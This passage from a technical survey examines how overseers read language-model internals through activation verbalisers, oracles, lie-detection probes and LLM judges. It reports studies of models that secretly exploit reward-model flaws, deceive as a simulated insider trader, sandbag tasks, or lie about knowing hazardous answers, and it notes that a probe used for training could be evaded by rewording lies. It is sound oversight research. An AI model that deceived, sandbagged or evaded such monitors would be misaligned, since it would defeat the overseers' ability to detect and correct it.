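Some of the missing details may never have reached the activation. A linear probe that predicted the conversation's content directly from the activation gained 17% on the same near misses, but showed no reliable gain once Denamganaï reworded the true account. The score for reading the conversation is somewhat inflated, because a language model that had read the conversation discarded any rivals it didn't consider clearly wrong. The comparison therefore shows that an overseer should prefer the conversation when it answers the question, but not that the verbaliser missed a distinction the subject was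 making at that point.

### A hint the text leaves out

Overseers need a verbaliser most for facts about the model's processing that the conversation doesn't reveal. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint had changed the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. For example, the model answers B without a hint, but D when the prompt adds that a Stanford professor favours D. In a matched control, the professor favours B and the model stays with B. In both cases the model gives the answer the hint recommends, so only the run without a hint shows which answer the hint changed.

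A linear probe on the activation just before the answer ranked a case where the hint had changed the answer above a control 72 to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. Yet none of the 465 NLA descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was due. No judge or other monitor reading them gained more than 8%.

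This comes closer than the near-miss test to meeting both parts of the standard for a mismatch. The run without a hint shows that the hint changed the subject's behaviour, the probe shows that the activation carries related information, and the description omits that information. However, the probe may have detected disagreement between the hint and the model's own answer rather than the hint's influence, because the two agreed in every control and disagreed in every other case. The NLA text didn't mention the disagreement either.

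The test covers only one position in the prompt, so an NLA might mention the hint at another. Denamganaï chose that position because the probe worked best there on Qwen. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better on the hint, and its text gave the judge a gain of 19% on the near misses. However, Denamganaï gave the oracle only a general request to describe the text. A direct question about hints would have been closer to what oracles are trained to answer.

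### Invented details

NLA descriptions also contain false statements about the input, which researchers call *confabulations*. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. An LLM judge split each description into claims, compared them with the source text, and found that 76 to 93% of them were contradicted or unsupported. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Scott Gellell.

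A judge who saw only one of these descriptions could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The invented names in the example are wrong, but they correctly indicate that the text is about somebody's real name. The confabulation rate also somewhat overstates the error, because a description may mention words that the subject expects to come next. Such a claim has no support in the source but could correctly describe the activation.

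Findings conflict on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly constant rate of confabulation throughout training on Claude models. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three smaller open models, false or unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different subject models and judges, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

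The reconstruction objective does little to reward a verbaliser for getting the details right. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in the descriptions that a released NLA for Qwen produced, and checked whether the reconstruction became worse. It became detectably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it depended mostly on the general subject matter.

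Some true distinctions earn no reward at all. When h and its reconstruction both have length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the lowest average loss for a given description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. With no description, the average is zero and the loss is 2. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but left and right also average to zero, so the loss is still 2. The verbaliser gains nothing by reporting this distinction, however important it is to the subject.

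Real activations will rarely cancel out so exactly, but the example shows that a verbaliser can learn to leave out information that would help a reader. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, which rewards a description for helping to remove noise from an activation. In their three models, this signal kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation.

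### Oracles that miss the word they trained on

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found a case where training a verbaliser on activations from the model under investigation made it worse, though an overseer might expect this to help. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives clues to a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. They then trained an activation oracle on each copy's activations and asked the oracle for the secret word.

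The effect was clearest for copies that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. Counting closely associated words as correct raised the last figure to 51%. For copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

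Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle held the information but didn't report it. One possible reason is that the word leaves a trace in all of a copy's activations, whatever the training question is. A signal that is always present doesn't help the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle may learn to ignore it. If so, the oracle would be most likely to miss a persistent goal or belief, which is what an auditor would most want to find.

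### Evidence that the descriptions track the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the confabulations and recommend reading NLA text for themes instead of details. In their tests, claims about the theme of a passage were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly name the dynasty but cite a chronicle the text doesn't mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

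Editing the NLA's description provides stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The model then wrote about "a ferocious mouse" instead of "a starving rabbit". The edit worked about half the time.

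In a second experiment, the prompt asked Opus for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it must have done more than promote a particular word. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

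These edits are also evidence against a private code, at least for the words involved. If the verbaliser and its reconstructor had used "rabbit" to mean something else, replacing it with "mouse" would probably not have produced a mouse.

Other methods confirmed some of the findings from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. A reader that only summarised an English prompt would be unlikely to mention Russian so early.

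In another case, a code tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA text suggested that Opus had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate analysis tracing the influence of SAE features on the output supported this.

The researchers also tested NLAs on a complete audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a made-up Oxford study of flaws in reward models and then learned to exploit those flaws secretly. AI agents had to find out why this model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help.

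This success doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection. The NLA began as a copy of the model it was auditing, so it had also learned about the Oxford study and could have supplied that knowledge itself. The activations do seem to have mattered, though. NLAs trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, but those trained on a later layer did not, although both started with the same knowledge. For an auditor with access to the subject's weights, a reader that shares the subject's knowledge may be an advantage, as long as the auditor treats its statements as leads to check.

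### Planted facts and new distinctions

PersonaQA adds new facts to familiar categories. A reader that has never encountered Zephyrball still has the concept of a sport, and the question indicates that the answer is a sport. The secret words in the guessing game are ordinary English nouns. Even the influence of a hint, which the NLA descriptions left out, is easy to put into words.

Teaching the subject a new way of dividing inputs would require a different experiment. Researchers could train it to treat two groups of sentences differently according to a rule that cuts across the reader's usual categories, confirm from its behaviour that it had learned the rule, and then check whether the reader described the two groups differently. The reader could fail by using one familiar word for both groups, or by naming a topic that happened to be more common in one of them. The experiments with invented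 people, secret words or hints could not detect either error.

A verbaliser might pass such a test because it writes sentences and could describe an unfamiliar group in a phrase where a one-word label would fail. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that the model can't put some information in activations into words at all. Their example is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which other methods can detect even though the model may be unable to state it.

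## Concept probes tested where a concept and its correlates separate

A concept probe returns only a number, so it can't output a made-up name or favourite sport. But that number may measure something other than the concept the overseer chose.

### From labelled examples to a direction

A linear probe for lying, trained on honest and dishonest replies, turns the activation h for each reply into a probability that the reply is dishonest:

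p = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is again the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b to reduce the average of −log p over the dishonest replies plus the average of −log(1 − p) over the honest ones. For a dishonest reply, −log p is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 2.3 when p = 0.1. Researchers then treat w as the model's direction for lying.

This loss is low for any direction that sorts the examples correctly, and there are often many such directions. *Probing the Probes* trained each probe on 100 images, far fewer than the number of values in an activation. For each of the 148 concepts tested, it found a direction that classified every training image correctly.

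A probe can therefore succeed for three reasons. The subject may use the concept to produce its output, it may encode the concept without using it, or the probe may have found a correlate, something that accompanies the concept in the training examples.

### Control tasks and causal removal

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the related worry that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

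A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the network could memorise almost any set of tags, its high accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that a probe must learn a control task's random labels without help from the activations. The paper's own probing method scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it look unselective, although another test had suggested the opposite. Control tasks also can't show whether a probe is tracking a correlate instead of the concept. A harm probe that tracked violent vocabulary would still have high selectivity, because it would do badly on random labels.

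Amnesic probing, the removal test described earlier, checks whether a model uses what a probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* using BERT, another early language model. They deleted one probe direction after another until linear probes did hardly better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

A probe on BERT identified whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Yet removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before. Removing detailed part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.5%. BERT's predictions therefore didn't depend on the phrase boundaries it encoded at this layer. The result varies somewhat by task, since removing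 the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point when BERT had to predict hidden words.

Removal works as a test only if the probe has found the right direction. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on a correlate even when the concept alone would classify every example correctly. This happens because training favours a wide margin between the two classes.

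Suppose each activation has two values, one for the concept and one for a correlate. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative examples are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The concept value alone separates them, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weighting both values equally increases that distance to √2 (about 1.41), so a probe that maximises the margin gives the correlate as much weight as the concept. Deleting the probe's direction therefore removes part of both the concept and the correlate. If the model then performs worse, it may have used only the correlate.

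### A horse probe trained without horses

*Probing the Probes* tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from correlates, using ResNet50, a network that classifies images. For each concept, the study trained an ordinary probe and collected images that the probe wrongly accepted. It then trained another probe with these mistakes as its positive examples, so the new "horse" probe had never been trained on an image of a horse.

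The probes trained on mistakes still averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet".

The method explains some of this similarity, because the ordinary probe selected the images for the other probe. A false positive for "horse" might also be a cow, and four legs are more than an accidental feature of horses. But the 74% shows that a probe can close most of the gap between guessing and ordinary accuracy without a single example of its concept.

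The researchers propose three measures of alignment with the intended concept. *Hard accuracy* uses images with randomised backgrounds, as described earlier. The *segmentation score* is the share of the probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe responds to changes that leave the concept in place, such as flipping the image or replacing its background:

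R = 1 − average of |v·Δh| / ‖Δh‖

Here v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and Δh is the change in the activation. The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained to match the object's outline. "Position-free" probes use the same weights everywhere in the image.

| Probe | Normal accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
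| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Outline-trained | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, position-free | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Outline-trained, position-free | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |

Hard accuracy is the most revealing of these measures. On randomised backgrounds, the ordinary probe did only five points better than guessing. Probes trained on the outlines had an obvious advantage on the segmentation score. A high robustness score is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in a space with so many dimensions would also score close to 1.

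These results show that the probes relied on backgrounds, but they don't show how ResNet50 itself represents a horse. The best hard accuracy was only 61%, so either the network has no clean linear "horse" direction at this layer or none of the methods found it. Images with substituted backgrounds are also unusual and may confuse the network as well as the probe. There is some evidence that the directions affect the network's output. Moving activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

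### Falsehoods, lies, deception and role-play

A falsehood is an untrue statement, whatever the speaker believes. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be untrue. Deception is an attempt to mislead, sometimes by saying something true. In role-play, the speaker voices a character whose beliefs may differ from the speaker's own.

A model that misremembers a date states a falsehood but doesn't lie. A model playing a flat-earther also states falsehoods, but it doesn't deceive a user who asked for the character. Whether it has lied depends on whether the relevant belief is the character's or the default assistant's.

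Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, judge lies against the default assistant's belief, meaning what the model consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They count the claims of a model playing a flat-earther as lies because false content might mislead a user whatever the model's reason for producing it. An overseer interested in intent could reasonably label the same replies as honest acting.

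The researchers gave three models 15 personas, with prompts such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", and asked factual questions such as whether the Moon landing was staged. They tested eight existing probes and a version of one adapted to chat. In the *own-prompt* test, they kept each reply with the prompt that produced it. True replies always followed the assistant prompt and false replies followed a persona prompt, so a probe that merely detected personas could get a perfect score. In the *shared-prompt* test, they placed both the true and the false replies after the persona prompt.

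Three further tests set truth against one correlate at a time.

- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds reward false answers, which makes the next false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but allows the model to answer either way.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

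The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with each existing probe named after its developers. Scores are AUROC values, the probability that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| Probe | What its training examples contrast | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
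|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger Truth | True and false statements, without chat formatting | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Marks/Bürger Lie | The same statements, as assistant replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Zou RepE | Instructions to be honest or untruthful, before the same true facts | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | The same, with "dishonest" for "untruthful" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
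| Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay | Honest and deceptive replies by characters with an incentive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Cooney Did-You-Lie | Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Cundy DolusChat | Replies that repeat or contradict information in the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| MacDiarmid Contrast Pair | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
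| Goldowsky-Dill Self-Description | "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | True and false statements, plus true answers that disobey instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The training contrasts explain many of the failures. The two RepE probes learned from true statements that followed different instructions, so their training examples included no false statements. Every existing probe except Self-Description scored below 0.5 on the compliance test, and most rated an obedient wrong answer as more truthful than a disobedient right one. Self-Description ranked answers in reverse on the own-prompt test.

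### Better training data, same model

Von Klinski and colleagues built their new probe to separate truth from obedience. They added examples in which the model is told to answer "No" to every question and then asked, for instance, whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labelled "Yes" as honest and "No" as deceptive. On the same topics as Marks/Bürger Lie, adding these examples raised the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00 and the shared-prompt score from 0.89 to 0.98.

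The subject model was the same throughout, so its activations already contained a direction that separated true from false answers. For this model and these tests, most of the failures came from training data that didn't separate truth from obedience. The model may still have the overseer's distinction despite these failures, though a readable direction isn't evidence that the model uses it.

The Did-You-Lie probe's results are harder to explain. A conspiracy theorist who says the Moon landing was real has lied by the character's own standards, so the model's answer to "Did you lie?" might reflect the character's viewpoint. When the researchers placed both replies after the assistant prompt instead, the probe's score rose from 0.33 to 0.99. But it also scored 0.99 in the Nora test, where following the character's belief should have lowered its score. On Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect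 on all three correlates but scored only 0.17 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other correlates probably remain unidentified.

The new probe also did worse on some fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, its shared-prompt score was 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books, compared with an average of 0.90. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on so much text about such worlds that their facts have become entangled with real ones. If so, the model may distinguish several kinds of truth while the probe's label allows for only one, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

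### Distinctions that "true" and "false" leave out

Better evidence for this kind of distinction comes from role-play. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with false statements on similar topics that he or she would have rejected.

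The researchers presented each statement as the model's own and then challenged it. The model defended 14.2% of the falsehoods its character would have believed, but only 0.5% of the other falsehoods. A more intensive form of character training raised these figures to 62% and 13.5%. The model therefore treats the two kinds of falsehood differently, but labeling both "false" puts them in one group.

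The ordinary character training raised a truth probe's score for the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. A separate probe could distinguish the two groups of falsehoods, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). That figure alone means little, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, but it fits the difference in behaviour.

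The overseer's concept of a lie may also combine several distinctions that the model represents separately. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, but failed on sycophantic lies. Training on all the kinds together restored strong performance, so a general truth direction exists, and the failure was partly due to narrow training data. But directions specific to one kind of truth steered the model more effectively than general ones. This suggests that the model relies on the narrower distinctions, which a single truth score would hide.

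### From role-play to insider trading

Overseers mostly want deception probes to work in situations unlike those the probes were trained on. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B had a reason to lie. They tested it on a simulated trader deciding whether to report its use of inside information, the same trader when asked to confirm that it hadn't used any, and *sandbagging*, in which the model deliberately does badly at a task.

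The probe's AUROC was 0.71 for the trader's reports, 0.87 for the confirmations and 0.61 for sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each situation scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the activations contained enough information to detect the deception. Training on role-play examples had given the original probe a direction that didn't transfer.

Yoo and Skapars then restricted the directions the probe could use. They took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and added them one at a time, each time keeping the one that most improved the score on the new situation. They still fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. Between 8 and 15 directions raised the score to about 0.93 for the reports and 0.83 for sandbagging. These scores are an upper bound, because choosing the directions required labels from the new situation, which an overseer would not normally have.

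To choose without those labels, they showed a language model the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction and asked it to rate how useful the direction would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 directions it gave the highest rating in two runs. One of these directions contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details.

| Test | All directions | Chosen by the language model | Chosen with the test's own labels |
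|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice closed 78% of the gap for the reports and 25% for sandbagging. It helped most where the new situation resembled the old one. The model's descriptions were not always a good guide. For example, the model gave a low rating to a direction that seemed to contrast medical leave with project updates, but the search with labels chose that direction for both the reports and sandbagging.

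Only five directions were chosen for more than one situation. That could mean the model distinguishes between different kinds of deception, but a search among overlapping directions can also pick different ones arbitrarily. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any of the directions to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

### "I do not know the answer"

A harder test compares lies and honest answers with identical wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) used cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Some denials were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and others were honest.

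The researchers built *persona directions* by subtracting a model's average activation in honest roles from its average in deceptive roles. One of these, based on roles that deny what they know, responded to the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was a lie. On Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know the answer.

The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." The three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which scored up to 0.73. A *knowledge direction* did better. The researchers built it by asking the model questions it could answer and questions nobody could answer, writing the same denial after each, and taking the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral,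 only just exceeded the random range on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies.

On Llama, this result nearly meets both parts of the standard for a mismatch. The model's answers show that it knew some facts and not others, and the persona directions did not capture that difference when the wording was the same. However, the lies and the honest denials were responses to different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect the topic. An ordinary supervised probe did about as well, scoring 0.78.

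The persona directions do affect behaviour. When Al Zami and colleagues added one to Llama's activations in 27 role-play scenarios, the model's rate of disclosing a hidden fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20. Two random directions had no such effect. They think the persona direction may work through the deceptive characters' manner of speaking. An overseer's label for a direction can therefore be wrong even if the model uses that direction.

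### A useful detector with the wrong concept

A probe that responds to things other than truth may still be useful to an overseer if it catches lies. Six of the nine existing probes in the persona study also responded to such things, yet scored at least 0.86 when each reply stayed with its own prompt. When Al Zami and colleagues left the hazardous questions out of their tests on Llama, the direction that transferred best was built from flattering and non-flattering roles, none of them deceptive. It scored 0.94, against 0.92 for their best deception-based direction.

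This is a good reason to use a probe as an alarm, provided the correlate still accompanies lying wherever the overseer uses the probe. It is a weaker reason to treat the probe as a description of the model or to use it as a training signal. If developers penalised a model for scoring high on a probe that detects denials, the model could lower its score by rewording its lies.

Even a probe that ranks answers well can be a poor lie detector. One of Al Zami and colleagues' ordinary probes ranked the hazardous-question lies well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's standard threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary answers. When the researchers instead set the threshold separately for each dataset, to flag 1% of its honest answers, the best direction on Llama caught an average of 47% of the lies. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 answers were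 lies, a detector would flag 47 lies and 99 honest answers, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

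## Controlled edits and validity studies of LLM judges

A probe learns its concept from labelled examples, whereas an LLM judge has to interpret a concept given in words, such as "penalise claims that go beyond the evidence".

### From a rubric to a verdict

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, borrow a four-level account of measurement from the social sciences. The levels are a broad idea, such as good writing; a narrower definition of it; a scoring procedure based on that definition; and the resulting scores. With an LLM judge, the rubric contains the definition and the scale, and the judge model does the scoring.

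An overseer can choose the wrong concept when writing the rubric. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of AI agents working in teams. The test was meant to count falsehoods that an agent asserted, but the question given to the judge covered any statement incompatible with the facts, so an agent could be marked down for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the original scoring, so a better judge would not have helped.

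An LLM judge can introduce another concept when it interprets a rubric. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that if a rubric term has several meanings, the judge must pick one, and its verdict then appears to follow directly from the rubric.

Researchers also reword rubrics. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that asked LLM judges to rate the fluency of summaries in the SummEval benchmark. The original instructions asked human raters whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. One paper wrote its own definition of fluency, which added spelling and word choice, another gave no definition, and the third kept the original wording but called the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder.

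### Seven judges and two kinds of edit

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim starts to go beyond its evidence. A claim can do this in what they call *scope*, by covering too many cases, or *strength*, by expressing too much certainty.

Suppose the evidence supports the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin." Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim's scope, and deleting "may" makes the claim stronger. Moving "in this basin" to the front changes only the word order. A valid judge should change its verdict after either of the first two edits and keep it after the third.

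The judges graded each sentence, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into pass-or-fail verdicts. For example, a judge might give the original sentence 4.0, the "all basins" version 2.0, the version without "may" 3.5 and the reordered version 3.9. With a cut-off of 3, only the "all basins" version fails, so the judge misses the deleted "may". With a cut-off of 3.95, the judge catches both changes to the claim but also fails the harmless reordering.

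Chen and colleagues therefore report two measures together:

- **S**, or stability, is the share of style edits that leave the verdict unchanged.
- **R**, or response to real change, is the share of claim edits that change the verdict.

In the example, the lower cut-off gives S = 1 and R = 0.5, and the higher one gives S = 0 and R = 1. To compare judges fairly, the researchers used cut-offs at which every judge had an S of at least 0.90.

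To decide which edits belonged in the test, three human annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked whether either sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. After this check, 246 claim edits and 96 style edits remained.

Across the seven judges, the verdict changed after about 5% of the style edits (mean S = 0.945) and 32% of the claim edits (mean R = 0.319). The judges therefore responded to the claim but missed about two thirds of the real changes. R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the averages for each kind of edit.

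| Edit | Type | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Restate one observation as a standing property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier such as "substantially" | Strength | 23.5% |
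| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Style | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal register | Style | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Style | 2.9% |

All seven judges caught scope edits more often than strength edits (38.3% versus 26.2% on average), although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was only 0.3 percentage points. The two groups overlap, since judges noticed a missing condition more often than a wider population. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another way of grouping the edits fits the results about as well, so the differences between individual edits are more informative than the division into scope and strength.

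The stability figure, S, is probably too favourable because it doesn't cover added length, which other studies have found can sway judges. Two kinds of style edit made sentences longer, but the researchers excluded both because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the claim had stayed the same. One annotator usually thought that a more precise description changed the claim.

R may understate what the judges detected, because a grade can fall without crossing the cut-off. Chen and colleagues don't report results for each of the four domains they tested, so the failures could be concentrated in one of them. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better.

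### Labels that a surface rule can predict

Developers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with existing preference labels. Chen and colleagues tested whether this comparison could reveal a judge that ignores content. They trained simple classifiers on surface features such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters, which lack the evidence needed to assess a claim.

When these classifiers compared two responses, they matched 55 to 67% of the labels in four public datasets, where guessing would match 50%. The highest match, 67.4%, was with human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's designers had tried to prevent models from succeeding by preferring longer answers, and as a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right for 59.7% of the pairs.

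A judge that matches two thirds of the MT-Bench votes may therefore be responding only to style. A judge with much higher agreement must also be using something else, but the agreement rate doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the quality the developers wanted to measure.

### Fluency scores that fall when the facts change

Edits can also show whether a judge distinguishes between criteria. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) edited texts such as summaries in 18 ways, each designed to damage a particular quality. Human annotators checked which criteria each edit should affect. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell on four criteria.

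| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |
| Change the order of sentences | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Delete a sentence | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

In one example, the source recommended a Samsung tablet, but the edited summary advised against buying one. The new sentence was grammatical, but edits of this kind lowered GPT-3.5's fluency score by an average of 2.80 points. Reordering the sentences barely changed the coherence score, although the annotators thought it should. GPT-3.5's fluency scores therefore also reflected accuracy, and its coherence scores missed much of what people meant by coherence.

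GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically whether the prompt gave only the word "fluency" or a detailed explanation, which suggests that it relied on a meaning it had already learned. Telling it to consider only the stated criterion helped only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 detected more of the relevant changes but was also more affected by irrelevant ones. Both models are now old, so these results don't give a failure rate for current judges.

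Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, looked for merged criteria without editing the responses. Their judges scored answers for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. The judges may confuse the criteria, but better answers may also be both more correct and more complete. Hu and colleagues have stronger evidence of merging, because they changed one quality at a time and because GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria were more closely correlated than human scores of the same texts.

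Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the criteria determined the overall verdict. They fitted the verdict o as a weighted sum of the five criterion scores f,

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + ε

where ε is the part the weighted sum doesn't explain. Allowing for curves and interactions between criteria explained only a few percentage points more. Even then, 26% of the variance remained unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning.

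The unexplained part could come from criteria outside the rubric, but some of it could be noise. Under the rubric, judges also had to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. A judge that followed this instruction might give safety more weight in a medical answer than in a poem, and a formula with fixed weights would leave that difference unexplained.

### When the rubric doesn't pick a winner

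A judge may have to make a value judgment that the rubric leaves out. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and uses no more than 12 words. The rubric rewards all four qualities but assigns them no weights.

If each of A's strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's has 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Both sets of weights are consistent with the rubric, so a judge that names a winner has added a preference that isn't in the rubric.

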